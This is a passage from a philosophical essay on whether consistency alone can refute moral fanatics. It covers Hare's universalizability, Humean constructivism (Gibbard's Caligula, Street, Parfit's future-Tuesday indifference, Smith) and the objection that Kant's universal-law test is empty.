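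City-block distance protects the victims in both cases, and would do so even if the fanatic's preference were +5,000. But it would not protect them against a majority with weak preferences. If six people each wanted the persecution with strength +1 and the five victims still opposed it with strength −8, the middle value of the eleven preferences would be +1, and the persecution would go ahead. Averaging would rule it out, because the total is 6 − 40 = −34. A third measure, which Rabinowicz mentions in passing, uses only the largest single difference. It puts the uniform preference halfway between the two extremes, at +1 for the original fanatic and +21 for the fervent one, so the persecution goes ahead in both cases.

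Consistency gives no reason to prefer one of these methods to another. Each gives the fanatic the same preference about all six situations, which is all that universalizability requires, and he would be just as consistent with +10 throughout as with −5 or −8. Rabinowicz requires the measure of distance to be impartial, so that it doesn't favour the situation that happens to be actual. But all three measures meet this requirement and still lead to different conclusions about whether the persecution should go ahead.

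The principle of minimal change also needs a defence. Someone who gives up a belief loses something she took to be true, which is a reason to give up no more beliefs than necessary. Rabinowicz finds no equivalent reason for preferences, except perhaps that large changes are harder to make than small ones. That reason doesn't help much against a fanatic, who could well find it harder to give up a lifelong ideal than five preferences he has just acquired through imagination.

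Rabinowicz was also puzzled that Euclidean distance gives the utilitarian answer, and he admitted that he couldn't explain it. The measure gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a concern for fairness, whereas utilitarians care only about the total. Elstein suggests that we already average when our own desires conflict, by letting a very strong desire count for proportionately more, and that the Euclidean measure extends this habit to conflicts between people. This may well be how sensible people decide, but someone who consistently settled his inner conflicts by another rule would not be contradicting himself.

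In *Hare's Error*, Gale objects more generally that universalizability does not entail equal consideration of everyone's preferences. It requires only that a person weigh people's preferences the same way in all similar cases. The fanatic could adopt a rule that the preferences of people of a certain descent count for a tenth as much as other people's. The rule names nobody, and he could apply it to himself. His preference of +10 would then outweigh a total opposition of −4 by any of the methods that add or average. Hare would reply that conditional reflection has already given the fanatic the victims' preferences at full strength, but that principle only establishes what he wants for each imaginary case. He still needs a rule for combining the cases.

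The fervent fanatic at +50 may seem unrealistic. Elstein argues that the only plausible way to compare the strength of different people's preferences is to assume that each person's preferences, taken as a whole, are as strong as anyone else's. A desire then counts according to its place among that person's other desires. A victim's wish to escape persecution is presumably near the top of her list, so even a man who cared about almost nothing except his ideal could outweigh at most one victim, not five. This would make Hare's optimism much more reasonable, but a fanatic could reject this assumption about how to compare people's preferences without being inconsistent. Even if he accepted it, many fanatics could together outweigh their victims. Six at +10 would outweigh the five victims by 60 to 40.

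### Must we share the preferences we understand?

Every repair in the table assumes conditional reflection, which appears to be false in some simple cases. Rabinowicz points out that someone can know he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist without now wanting to cause pain in that case. He considers the preference corrupt and doesn't endorse it. Elstein offers less dramatic examples. A woman can know that she would want heroin if she were a willing addict, and that she would want to eat a lot of crisps if she falsely believed they were healthy, without now wanting heroin or crisps for herself in those cases.

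The suffering example probably made the principle look better than it is. Plausibly, nobody can understand agony without wanting to avoid it, but people can understand what it is to want something without wanting it themselves.

Rabinowicz therefore suggests qualifying the principle, and perhaps treating it as a requirement of rationality instead of a truth about the concept of a self. The standard way to show that someone violates such a requirement is to show that she could be exploited. Bas van Fraassen showed that someone who violates a related principle about beliefs will accept a set of bets certain to lose her money, as long as she thinks the situation in question has some chance of arising. Rabinowicz had once hoped for a similar argument about preferences. But the probability that the fanatic will be in exactly his victim's position is zero, so nobody can offer him the bets, and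 he can violate conditional reflection without being exploited in this way.

Elstein defends a restricted version. He argues that when we imagine being someone else, we take on her interests and normally her preferences too, because people usually prefer what is good for them. If we have a positive reason to think a preference is mistaken, we correct it. Most of us would want treatment for ourselves if we were sadists, just as we would if we were addicts.

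This deals with the heroin and crisps examples, and it doesn't let the fanatic dismiss his victims' preferences merely because they differ from his own. Their wish to live doesn't rest on any factual error. But the sadist need not have made a factual error either. Elstein accepts that there are no good grounds for excluding the preferences of an imagined incurable sadist, and adds that we would probably feel some sympathy for the sadist.

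Preferences about other people's lives, which Ronald Dworkin called external preferences, are a separate difficulty. An example is the wish that one's friends prosper and one's enemies suffer. If such preferences count, people with many well-wishers get more than their share of consideration, and people whom everyone hates get less. Hare was inclined to count all preferences. Gibbard argued that conditional reflection does not apply to external ones, and Elstein agrees. A man can know what it would be like to care passionately about the survival of Venice without now wanting Venice to survive in the case where he cares about it.

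If external preferences are excluded, the crowd of fanatics becomes much less dangerous. None of the six has to acquire the others' desire for the persecution, so each compares only his own +10 with his victims' −40 and ought to give way. But each still has his own preference, because he had it before he began to imagine anything, and if it is strong enough it can still outweigh his victims' preferences.

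Hare acknowledged the problem in 1988, in his replies to critics. He imagined someone who wants homosexuals imprisoned so strongly that he would prescribe prison for himself if he were homosexual, even after fully representing to himself what a homosexual prisoner goes through. Hare wrote that "we cannot argue with him", but added that the man could not argue with us either if we are not bound to share external preferences. Twenty-five years after *Freedom and Reason*, Hare still could not refute every fanatic, although the remaining ones had to be much more extreme.

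Elstein thinks Hare gave up too early. The fanatic knows that other people have no reason to count his fanatical preference, since it does not carry over to them. He therefore can't prescribe counting it in situations where he is one of those people, and so, Elstein argues, he can't universally prescribe treating it as a reason. If the fanatic says that his ideal is a moral principle and more than a preference, Elstein asks for a justification and holds that only universalizability could provide one.

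The first part of this reply works against someone who regards his ideal as a personal taste. But Hare's fanatic thinks that everyone ought to share his ideal and that people who ignore it are blind, so he will readily prescribe that they should count it too. The rest of the reply is the demand for a justification, which goes beyond a demand for consistency. Elstein relies here on a separate argument that universalizability is a condition of being an agent.

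Munzer has the opposite worry, that Hare counts too many preferences. In critical thinking, equally strong preferences count equally whatever their content, so the Marquis de Sade's desire to torture people counts as much as Mother Teresa's desire to help the poor if the two are equally strong. Munzer considers a Roman crowd that prefers gladiatorial combat to any other entertainment, and gladiators who have no strong objection to the work. Hare answered that the Romans should have had chariot races or football games, which can be just as exciting. Munzer replies that football might have appealed to those Romans about as much as lawn bowling appeals to most of us, and that changing people's tastes uses resources they might prefer to spend on something else.

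Munzer also questions Hare's choice of preferences as the thing to universalize. A religious person might think that what matters about an action is whether God can accept it. She could apply this standard to everyone alike, and Munzer sees nothing in the logic of moral words that forbids it. If he is right, Hare's argument already contains a substantive moral premise, that what matters is the satisfaction of preferences. Hare could reply that to prescribe something is to express a preference. But even if the person making a moral judgement is expressing a preference, her judgement need not be about how well an action satisfies people's preferences.

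### Daskal's restricted argument

Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, tries to save part of the argument by giving up the claim that it leads all the way to utilitarianism. Hare applied conditional reflection to both preferences and prescriptions because he thought prescriptions express preferences. Daskal is unsure about preferences and relies on prescriptions, from which he thinks we can keep a critical distance. Someone who considers what he would prescribe in another person's position can ask whether that prescription rests on a sound view of what matters. He only has to adopt the prescriptions he regards as "evaluatively informed".

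One advantage is that the argument can help people who ask for too little. For example, a woman whose upbringing has taught her that she doesn't matter much may put up with bad treatment as a result. Hare's unrestricted principle reflects only the weak objections she actually has. Daskal says the person judging may have to give her interests more weight than she gives them herself.

Daskal holds that his argument places important constraints on moral judgements, though he does not claim that it establishes utilitarianism by itself. He thinks it could support a longer argument by Gibbard and Harsanyi, in which someone who complains about a rule is told that he would have agreed to it under fair conditions. Daskal's argument should also restrain many ordinary fanatics. A man who admits that his victims see their situation clearly and are right to value their own lives has to take seriously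 what he would prescribe in their place.

But the man making the judgement has to use his own values to decide which prescriptions are evaluatively informed. A Nazi could say that his victims fail to appreciate the importance of racial purity and that he may therefore discount what they prescribe, much as a kinder person discounts the self-contempt of the badly treated woman. We can correctly reply that she is worth more than she thinks and that racial purity is worth nothing, but these are claims about what has value, and he can reject them without contradicting himself.

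## The Humean view: any end can be held coherently

Each time Hare tried to refute the fanatic, he needed more than consistency. In 1963 he relied on most people's dislike of hunger and prison, and in 1981 on the principle that whoever fully understands a preference comes to share it. Followers of David Hume (1711–1776) would have expected this, because they hold that coherence determines what follows from a person's ends but never what those ends should be. A coherent person who wants to cause suffering has to take the necessary steps, just as one who wants to relieve it does.

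### Hume on reason and preference

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He said the same of choosing one's own ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, so the claim is not a defence of selfishness. He added that it is not contrary to reason to knowingly want a smaller good for oneself more than a larger one.

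Hume first argues that reason alone can't motivate anyone. He thought reasoning either works out relations among ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers what causes what. A merchant cares about the sum of his accounts only because he wants to pay his debts and needs to know how much he owes. Similarly, someone who cared about neither a cause nor its effect wouldn't care that one leads to the other. Reasoning can therefore direct a desire towards new objects but can't produce one by itself. Hume inferred that it can't stop a desire either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. This is what he meant by calling reason the "slave of the passions".

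The second argument concerns truth. A belief is false if it fails to match what it represents. Hume thought that a passion represents nothing, so it cannot contradict the truth. A man's anger, he said, no more refers to some other object than his thirst or his being more than five feet tall does. Hume allowed that we may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when someone chooses means that won't work. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the judgement. For example, a man who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent stops wanting it once someone convinces him that it doesn't.

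Hume's comparison of passions with height is a poor one, because people are angry with somebody about something, and their desires have objects too. But a Humean can concede this and keep the conclusion. If a woman believes there is bread in the cupboard and the cupboard is empty, her belief is wrong. If she wants there to be bread in it, the empty cupboard doesn't show that her desire is wrong, and she may go to the shop to buy some.

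Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, reconstructs the argument in terms of reasons. Wanting something as a means combines a desire for an end with a belief about what leads to it. There can be reasons for the belief, so there can be reasons for wanting the means. But a desire for an end contains no belief, so on Hume's view no reason can support it. Smith has a qualm about the claim that there can be reasons for wanting the means. He finds it odd that a reason for the belief should be enough to justify the combination if no reason supports the desire for the end. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher Smith is criticizing, rejected the conclusion outright because he thought everyone has a reason to want to avoid agony.

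Taken literally, Hume's second argument would also rule out most criticism of incoherence. If preferences were like heights, there would be nothing wrong with Nora's circular ranking of evicting, fining and warning her tenant. Hume's list of errors doesn't cover the would-be medical student either, since she knows she has to sit the exam. A more cautious Humean accepts formal requirements on preferences and intentions and claims only that they don't rule out any particular end. This version is harder to refute and is the one relevant to the fanatic.

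### The coherent Caligula

The best-known example of the cautious version is Allan Gibbard's Caligula, a thoroughly coherent agent who aims to maximize suffering. The Kantian philosopher Carla Bagnoli traces the example to a 1990 book, but *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) and *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* both credit Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999). The later date seems right, because Gibbard was replying there to Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a coherent agent is already committed to morality, and Caligula is an obvious counterexample to that claim.

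A man who wants as much suffering as possible could have consistent preferences. Suppose a doctor ranks outcomes by how much suffering they contain, preferring less, and his preferences are the reverse of hers. If she prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, he prefers C to B, B to A and C to A. His ranking could be circular only if hers were too. If she is indifferent between 50 units of suffering for certain and a fair coin toss between none and 100, he is also indifferent. She maximizes −S and he maximizes S, where S is the total amount of suffering, so any money pump that worked on him would have a counterpart that worked on her.

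The historical Caligula would probably have failed this test. A coherent Caligula would have to control his temper, keep his victims alive when he could make them suffer longer, and miss the games if he could do more harm elsewhere. If he counted all suffering alike, he would also have to welcome his own whenever it raised the total, which would make him a fanatic in Hare's sense. Conditional reflection might give him a strong wish to be spared if he were in his victims' place, but because of the no-conflict problem, he could have that wish and still torture them.

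Reversing the doctor's preferences leaves her coherent only if nothing else about her conflicts with the new preferences. Korsgaard would say that something does, because she thinks people can't value anything without also valuing humanity. If she is right, Caligula is incoherent even though his preferences are orderly. But her claim needs its own argument, because the ordinary requirements on preferences, and on means and ends, don't support it.

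### Street's eccentrics

The American philosopher Sharon Street included Caligula among the "ideally coherent eccentrics" in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Others in the group care above all about counting blades of grass or clasping their hands. None of them makes mistakes of fact or logic. Street used them to argue that what matters is contingent on the values a person starts with.

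This claim belongs to Humean constructivism. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* sets out Street's version. She begins with the practical point of view, which any creature occupies if it takes some things to be good or bad, required or optional. She describes this point of view without mentioning anything in particular that the creature values. On her theory, facts about what someone has reason to do are just facts about what follows from that person's own practical point of view. If a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and only a plane will get her there in time, she has a reason to take the plane even if she hasn't realized this. If she does realize that she needs a plane and still insists that she has no reason to take one, Street concludes that she never really judged that she had to get to Rome. So Street treats this much coherence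 as part of what it is to make such a judgement.

When two judgements conflict, Street gives priority to the one that is more deeply the agent's own. Her example is a woman with a nut allergy who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili, which contains nuts, and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. The second judgement takes priority because it supports many of her other values and is supported by them, so she ought not to eat the chili.

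Street's method settles a conflict between a person's values in favour of the one that runs deeper, whether or not it is the decent one. By this method, the fanatical official who keeps a childhood friend off the deportation list is right to do so if loyalty to his friends runs through most of his life and he adopted the ideology only last year. If the ideology runs deeper, he should add his friend's name to the list.

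In some cases, coherence may also fail to settle what a person has reason to do. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a person in a café who judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad, and also the salad over the soup. On Street's account, so direct a conflict means that she has made neither judgement, so she seems to have no reason to eat either dish, although both are nourishing and cheap. One might reply that she also judges that she ought to have lunch, and that this gives her some reason to take any sufficient means to it. But the same rule would give her some reason to kill herself, since that is a sufficient means of ending her hunger, and she has no such reason. If the official's loyalty and his ideology went equally deep, he too would have no reason either to report his friend or to protect him, which is hard to believe.

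Street concludes in *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012) that, if her theory is correct, morality doesn't follow from the standpoint of a valuer as such, and our relationship with it is "more contingent than that".

Caligula's coherence doesn't by itself show that coherence is the only constraint on ends. A moral realist, who thinks that some things matter whatever anybody values, can say that Caligula is coherent and wrong. Street replies that there are countless coherent systems of value, and that a realist who insists hers is the true one is like someone who insists she has won the lottery merely because she bought a ticket. But we know that each lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, whereas the moral truth wasn't drawn at random, and a realist may think it far more likely that agony is bad than that it is good. Street may object that this begs the question, because it relies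 on the realist's own moral beliefs, but it isn't incoherent. The eccentrics are therefore much better evidence that coherence leaves ends open than that nothing else constrains them.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit wanted to show that someone can be irrational in what he cares about without having any false beliefs. In 1984 he described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, unless they will occur on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, the man minds pain as much as anybody. But on any other day he would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He doesn't think that Tuesday's pain will hurt less or that somebody else will feel it.

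Parfit (1995) compared this imaginary attitude with a common one, the bias towards the near. People put off an ordeal even when they know that the delay will make it worse. Parfit claimed that the extra pain is a reason not to delay, and that distance in time is no reason to delay, because a later ordeal is no less painful and no less one's own. An ordeal on a Tuesday is also no less painful and no less one's own. If Parfit is right, Hume was wrong to think that only a false judgement can make a preference unreasonable.

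Street replied by asking what such a person would be like. She described two characters, and the first, Hortense, fits Parfit's wording. As Petersen retells it, Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. If she is good at planning, she has to stop herself from cancelling, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. But her Tuesday self will remember the plan and may try to outwit the thugs. Street called her "a person at war with herself". Hortense could avoid this conflict by paying for the anaesthetic, but then she would behave much like other people.

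She is also easy to exploit if she doesn't plan ahead. On Monday she might pay $10 to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, then pay another $10 on Tuesday morning to move it back, losing $20 with no change to the original date.

Petersen concludes that Hortense's practical reasoning is plainly incoherent, because her plans don't treat her as one agent over time. That seems too quick, since her preferences may be consistent at any given moment and people often change their minds without being irrational. Still, it is hard to call somebody coherent if she knows that she will reverse her priorities every Tuesday and reverse them again on Wednesday. Even if Hortense is incoherent, it doesn't follow that Hare's fanatic is. Her plans are unstable because her Tuesday self has the same body and bank account and can undo what she has done. The fanatic's opponents are his victims, or himself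 in a situation that never arises, so his plans can remain stable all his life.

Street's other character, Indy, never changes his mind. He is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays, because a quirk of his constitution detaches him from it, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, a blog post on Street's paper, Chappell (2009) points out that Indy's detachment doesn't depend on knowing the date. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. Indy doesn't look irrational, but that may be because he isn't suffering on Tuesdays. He would then have the ordinary preference for having his pains when they bother him least.

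Chappell therefore proposes a third reading, in which Indy's psychology is the same every day and his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. To test for this, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If necessary, he will be brainwashed on Tuesday into thinking it is Wednesday, so that detachment doesn't soften the suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that real indifference to future Tuesdays looks as irrational as ever.

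This is a good objection to Street's defence of Indy, and most people would probably agree that the man who chooses Tuesday has gone wrong. But Chappell doesn't identify two of the man's attitudes that clash. The man knows how each option would feel and always ranks them the same way. While the machine is running he will want the pain to stop, but only because the machine has given him a false belief about the date. A Humean can accept all this and call the man very strange. Parfit would agree that the man need not be incoherent, since the example was meant to show that rationality requires more than coherence.

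### Would informed people converge?

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) offered a way to keep much of Hume's psychology without accepting that ends are arbitrary. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains that he arrived at it by asking what it would take for someone's ends to be immune to reasoned criticism. The person's beliefs about means would have to be free of ignorance and error. Her desires for means would have to match in strength her desires for the ends and her confidence that the means would work. She would have to want anything she would want for its own sake if she vividly imagined it. Her desires would also have to be general enough and form a unified, coherent set.

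Smith saw that people could meet all these conditions and still want very different things. Truth keeps a belief from being arbitrary, but a desire is neither true nor false. He therefore added that something is desirable for its own sake only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were immune to criticism would converge on wanting it. If they would converge, people who corrected enough mistakes would end up wanting the same things, whatever they wanted at first.

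The demand for unity does little to rule out Caligula. An ordinary decent person cares about her children, her work, several friends and perhaps a football team, and she often can't unify these concerns. Caligula has one very general end, and everything else he wants is a means to it. If unity counts in favour of a set of desires, his may be better than hers in that respect.

The convergence requirement also means that a single coherent Caligula could deprive everyone else of a reason to relieve suffering for its own sake. Suppose a million fully informed and coherent people wanted to relieve suffering, and one equally informed and coherent Caligula wanted to increase it. Their desires would not converge, so on Smith's definition relieving suffering would not be desirable for its own sake, and nobody would have a reason to relieve it for its own sake. Smith recognized that his definition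 didn't guarantee that anything was desirable. He needed the further hypothesis that people would converge, and hence that nobody would keep Caligula's desires after full information and reflection.

Nobody can test this directly. People agree about a good deal, and argument and experience sometimes bring them closer together. But they belong to one species and grow up among other people, so their agreement is weak evidence about all possible agents. Smith had to prove that a fully coherent Caligula would change his mind, and can't simply assume it.

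Smith has given up the argument and now writes that the route he took in the book "leads to a dead end". He still thinks, against Hume, that people's ends are open to reasoned criticism, but he now looks for the basis of that criticism in the nature of agency.

### Does Caligula have a reason to torture?

The most common complaint about Street's view is that it gives people the wrong reasons. If an ideally coherent Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people for fun, the view seems to imply that he does. It also seems to imply that someone who could save a drowning child without sacrificing anything might have no reason to do it, if nothing she values supports it. Many philosophers consider this enough to refute the theory.

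A Humean constructivist can accept what the theory implies about Caligula but deny that it is as bad as it sounds. On this theory, each person's reasons depend on that person's values. A chess player has reason to take her opponent's queen, but her opponent has no reason to let her. Similarly, if we care about Caligula's victims, we have reason to condemn him and to stop him, by force if necessary, and his reasons for torturing them don't count against ours.

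But we also want to say that Caligula ought not to torture anybody, and the constructivist seems unable to say it. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, tries to solve this problem with a theory of language called non-indexical contextualism. On a simpler kind of relativism, "Torture is wrong" means "Torture is wrong by my standards". Caligula could agree that torture is wrong by our standards, so we would not be disagreeing with him. On the theory Barros favours, we and Caligula make conflicting claims about the same thing, but whether each claim is true depends on the standards of the person making it. We can therefore contradict Caligula when we say that he ought not to torture, and be right by our own standards.

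This explains how there can be a real disagreement, but Caligula can make the same speech about us. Barros suspects that people care more about having a definite answer to what they ought to do than about having an answer that holds for everyone, but grants that the available evidence doesn't settle this. Bagnoli objects that some moral judgements do claim authority over everyone, and a purely formal constructivism like Street's can't make sense of them. If we tell Caligula that torture is wrong, we don't normally mean that it is wrong by standards he doesn't share.

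Some Humeans try to answer this objection by assuming more at the outset. Julia Driver, whom Bagnoli quotes, suggests that certain reasons apply to all social beings, because they need to make themselves intelligible to one another. For example, another person's well-being might always give one at least some reason to act. Bagnoli replies that these Humeans recognize the aspiration to universal authority but do not fully justify it. Driver's suggestion would also do little against a fanatic, who can agree that his victims' well-being gives him some reason to spare them but insist that his ideal gives him a stronger reason not to. The argument would not apply at all to a Caligula who needed nobody to understand him.

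Expressivists have a simpler answer. They hold that a judgement about what someone has reason to do expresses the speaker's attitudes and doesn't report what follows from that person's values. In Gibbard's version, calling an action rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it. According to Eriksson's (1995) review of Gibbard's 1990 book, Gibbard refused to define "rational" by formal axioms because people can always ask whether something that satisfies the axioms is rational. An expressivist can therefore agree that Caligula is perfectly coherent and still call him irrational. She can also deny that he has any reason to torture, since she accepts no norm that gives him one. Bagnoli suggests that Street's position might be better put in expressivist terms.

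Caligula can use the same language to express his own norms and call us irrational for sparing people. The expressivist will say he is wrong, and a realist may reply that this only expresses another attitude. But an expressivist can condemn Caligula without thinking he could be argued out of his ends, and she can lock him up without first persuading him.

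## Kant's test of universal law and the charge that it is empty

An expressivist can condemn Caligula without finding any contradiction in what he wills. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), by contrast, thought that reason alone could reject some maxims, because nobody can consistently will that everyone should follow them. A maxim is a principle of action that states what a person does and for what purpose.

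In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant stated the test as the formula of universal law: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. To apply it, a person should act as if her will were about to make her maxim a law of nature, so that everyone in her situation would do the same.

### Two ways to fail

Philosophers distinguish two ways a maxim can fail Kant's test. If we cannot conceive the maxim as a law of nature without contradiction, it involves a contradiction in conception. If we can conceive it as a law but cannot consistently will it, it involves a contradiction in the will. Kant connected contradictions in conception with strict duties, such as not making false promises, and contradictions in the will with wider duties, such as helping people, which leave us some choice about what to do and how much.

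In Kant's best-known example, a man needs money and knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. His maxim is to borrow money whenever he believes he is short of it, and to promise repayment although he knows it will never happen. If this were a law of nature, everyone short of money would make such promises, and nobody would believe them. The man would have to imagine getting a loan by a false promise in a world where no lender believes such promises, so his maxim fails the first test.

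It also fails the second, since nobody can consistently will a law that he can't conceive. The borrower has another reason not to will it. Next month he may want to rent a room or hire a cart on credit, and he couldn't do either under a law that destroyed trust in promises.

The second test matters more for Kant's example of a well-off man who decides never to help anyone in trouble. Kant admitted that the human race could survive quite well under such a law. But he thought the man could not will it, because he may need help one day and would have left himself no hope of getting it. A hard enough man could answer that he would rather go without help even when he needed it. He would then be in the same position as Hare's fanatic, who escapes the debtor argument by accepting prison.

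Failing either test doesn't show that someone's actual attitudes conflict. The borrower doesn't want everyone to lie. Kant observed that people who break a duty normally want the opposite of their maxim to remain the general law, with an exception for themselves. He wrote that there is "actually no contradiction here", only a resistance of inclination to reason. Korsgaard (1985) adds in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that a contradiction in the universalized maxim is not a contradiction in the maxim itself. Kant therefore needed a separate argument that rational agents must act on maxims they can universalize, and he based it on autonomy, the capacity to act on laws one gives oneself. Someone who rejects that argument can fail the test and still be coherent. The fanatic, who makes no exception for himself, isn't the sort of wrongdoer Kant was describing.

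### Pistorius asks what makes a law good

*The Original Empty Formalism Objection* (2021) traces the objection that Kant's test is empty to Hermann Andreas Pistorius. Readers usually credit Hegel, who made it in 1802, long after Pistorius. Pistorius's *Review of the Groundwork* (1786) appeared anonymously in the journal *Allgemeine deutsche Bibliothek*.

Kant said that a good will is good because of the principle it acts on, not because of what it achieves. In passages that Timmermann translates in *The Law and the Good*, Pistorius asks whether it could be enough to act from respect for some law, "be it what it may, good or evil". He answers that this is impossible, since the law must be good. We therefore still need to know what makes a law good, and he thinks only its object or final end can do that.

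Hare's Nazi illustrates the worry, since he clearly respects his principle. Kant could reply that the principle must also be fit to serve as a universal law. But Pistorius would ask why anyone should obey a law merely because it has the right form.

Kant answered the review in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where he called its author truth-loving and astute. He agreed that his theory puts the law before the good and argued that the opposite order leads to hedonism. Merely picturing an object doesn't make anyone want it. If no law moves the will directly, Kant thought, an object can move it only by promising pleasure. People have to learn from experience what pleases them, so a theory that began with the good could never arrive at a law that holds for everyone.

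Kant also appealed to the way people use the word "good" for whatever is pleasant. Timmermann finds this weak, because an opponent can say that he doesn't mean pleasure by "good". The main argument has a similar gap, since it assumes that only a law or a prospect of pleasure could move the will. A realist would say that someone can be moved by seeing that another person's agony is bad.

Parfit (2006), in *Kant's arguments for his formula of universal law*, accuses Kant of confusing a principle that applies to people whatever they desire with one that only constrains the structure of their maxims. The principle "Prevent agony" could apply to everybody, including people who enjoy watching agony, yet it names a particular end. If Parfit is right, Kant gave up substantive requirements without a good reason.

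### A world without property

Hegel used another of Kant's examples to make his objection. Someone leaves money with a man for safekeeping and dies, and there is no record of the deposit. The man wonders whether to keep it, on the maxim of increasing his wealth by every safe means. Kant argued that if this maxim were a law, there would be no deposits.

Hegel asked what is contradictory about having no deposits. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), he wrote that the absence of property contains no more contradiction than the non-existence of this or that nation or family, or the death of the whole human race. Theft and murder contradict something we accept only if we have already accepted that property and human life ought to exist and be respected. The remark about nations applies directly to Hare's Nazi, who wants a world without a particular people. We can describe such a world without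 contradicting ourselves, however terrible it would be.

Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, finds three charges in Hegel's short passage. The test is empty if nobody can derive any duties from the idea of willing consistently alone. It is useless if it can't tell genuine duties from false ones among candidates that come from elsewhere. And it is dangerous if immoral maxims pass it, because people could then use the test to justify those maxims.

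Kantians can concede much of the first charge and still deny the other two. Allen Wood, in a note to his translation of Kant, points out that universalizability mostly serves to disqualify particular maxims. When Kant later set out a full system of ethical duties, he connected only the duty to help others with the formula of universal law. He derived the other fifteen from the formula of humanity, his rule about treating people as ends. But a test that only disqualified maxims would be enough to defeat the fanatic, provided that it disqualified the fanatic's maxim.

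### Maxims that defeat their own purpose

Korsgaard's reply to Hegel depends on what sort of contradiction Kant meant. On a logical reading, the action becomes inconceivable when everyone does it, because nobody can make a promise once the practice of promising no longer exists. On a teleological reading, the universalized maxim conflicts with some natural purpose, such as the purpose of self-love to preserve life. Korsgaard defends a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if its universal adoption would defeat the purpose stated in it. In Kant's example, a borrower plans to get money by making a false promise. If he wills that everyone do the same, he wills a world in which false promises don't get people money.

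On this reading, the borrower's mistake resembles that of the would-be medical student who doesn't intend to sit the entrance exam, because both will an end and undermine the means to it. They break a formal requirement that a cautious Humean also accepts. Korsgaard's answer to Hegel is that she needs no premise about the value of promising. The borrower can't say that the world could do without promises, because he is about to use one. Likewise, the man with the deposit relies on a system of deposits to get rich.

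She can also answer F. H. Bradley, a British follower of Hegel, who objected that the test condemns charity. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left to help, so the maxim of helping them seems to destroy itself. But the purpose of helping the poor is to relieve their poverty, and a world without poverty achieves this better than charity does.

Other Kant scholars dispute the reading. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical interpretation is more faithful to the text. Korsgaard admits that Kant's wording supports all three readings at different points, and she rests her case mainly on philosophical grounds, one of which is that the logical reading works badly for maxims of violence. Paul Dietrichson had imagined a woman whose maxim is to kill any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds.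 Korsgaard adds a purpose, changing the maxim to killing babies who cry more than average in order to get enough sleep. We can easily conceive of a world in which every parent does this. Killing depends only on the laws of nature, so it works however many people do it, whereas promising depends on a practice that too many lies would destroy.

The practical reading does better with some killings. Suppose a man is second in line for a job and considers murdering the candidate ahead of him. If everyone did this, he would be murdered in turn as soon as he got the job, so he couldn't keep it. Korsgaard generalizes the point using John Stuart Mill's idea that to want something is to want to be secure in having it. She argues that nobody could be secure if violence were the usual way of getting things.

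But she concedes that the appeal to security doesn't help with killing out of hatred or revenge, where the killer wants an immediate result rather than a lasting possession. She writes that Kant built his theory around the temptation to make an exception of oneself, and that it has difficulty with "a diseased purpose". She doesn't blame him, since selfishness is the sort of evil that tempts most people. But the gap is serious for anyone who hopes to use the test against fanatics.

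Kausar (2019), in *Hegel's Empty Formalism Critique*, argues that neither the logical nor the practical reading gives the right results unless we first put some content into the test. This seems too strong in the borrower's case, where his own purpose supplies all the content Korsgaard needs. It is more plausible for violence, where Korsgaard has to add that the killer wants to enjoy the result in safety, and not every killer does.

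### How to word a maxim

People can describe the same action in many ways, and the test's result may depend on the description. Freyenhagen imagines a footballer, loosely based on Eric Cantona, who is walking off the pitch when an opposing fan insults him. His maxim might be that whenever this particular fan insults him, a French player wearing number 7 for Manchester United, in this stadium on 25 January 1995, he will kick the matter at a certain spot. Everyone could adopt this maxim and hardly anything would change, since it applies at most once. Hare's creditor tried the same trick with a principle tailored to himself.

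Kantians reply that a person has to test the maxim she sincerely acts on. The footballer would have kicked the fan on another date, or if the fan had been in another seat, so those details aren't part of his real maxim. Kantians also require the maxim to describe a type of action and a means that would serve its purpose. According to Freyenhagen, they don't regard these restrictions as moral, because anybody who honestly wants to know whether she may act as she intends has to describe what she intends.

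Sincerity doesn't solve every case. Segregation laws in the American South barred black passengers from the front seats of buses, and Rosa Parks was among those who defied the rule. If her maxim was always to sit at the front, it fails, because a bus has too few front seats for everyone. If it was to oppose unjust institutions by permissible means, it passes, but she would already have to know that segregation is unjust and that sitting at the front is permissible.

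Kant's borrower could also narrow his maxim. Suppose he sincerely intends to make false promises only as long as most people keep theirs. If everyone in need followed this maxim, they would stop lying before promises became worthless, and he could still hope for his loan. A Kantian will rightly say that he is exploiting honest people, but then the objection is that he is unfair, not that he defeats his own purpose.

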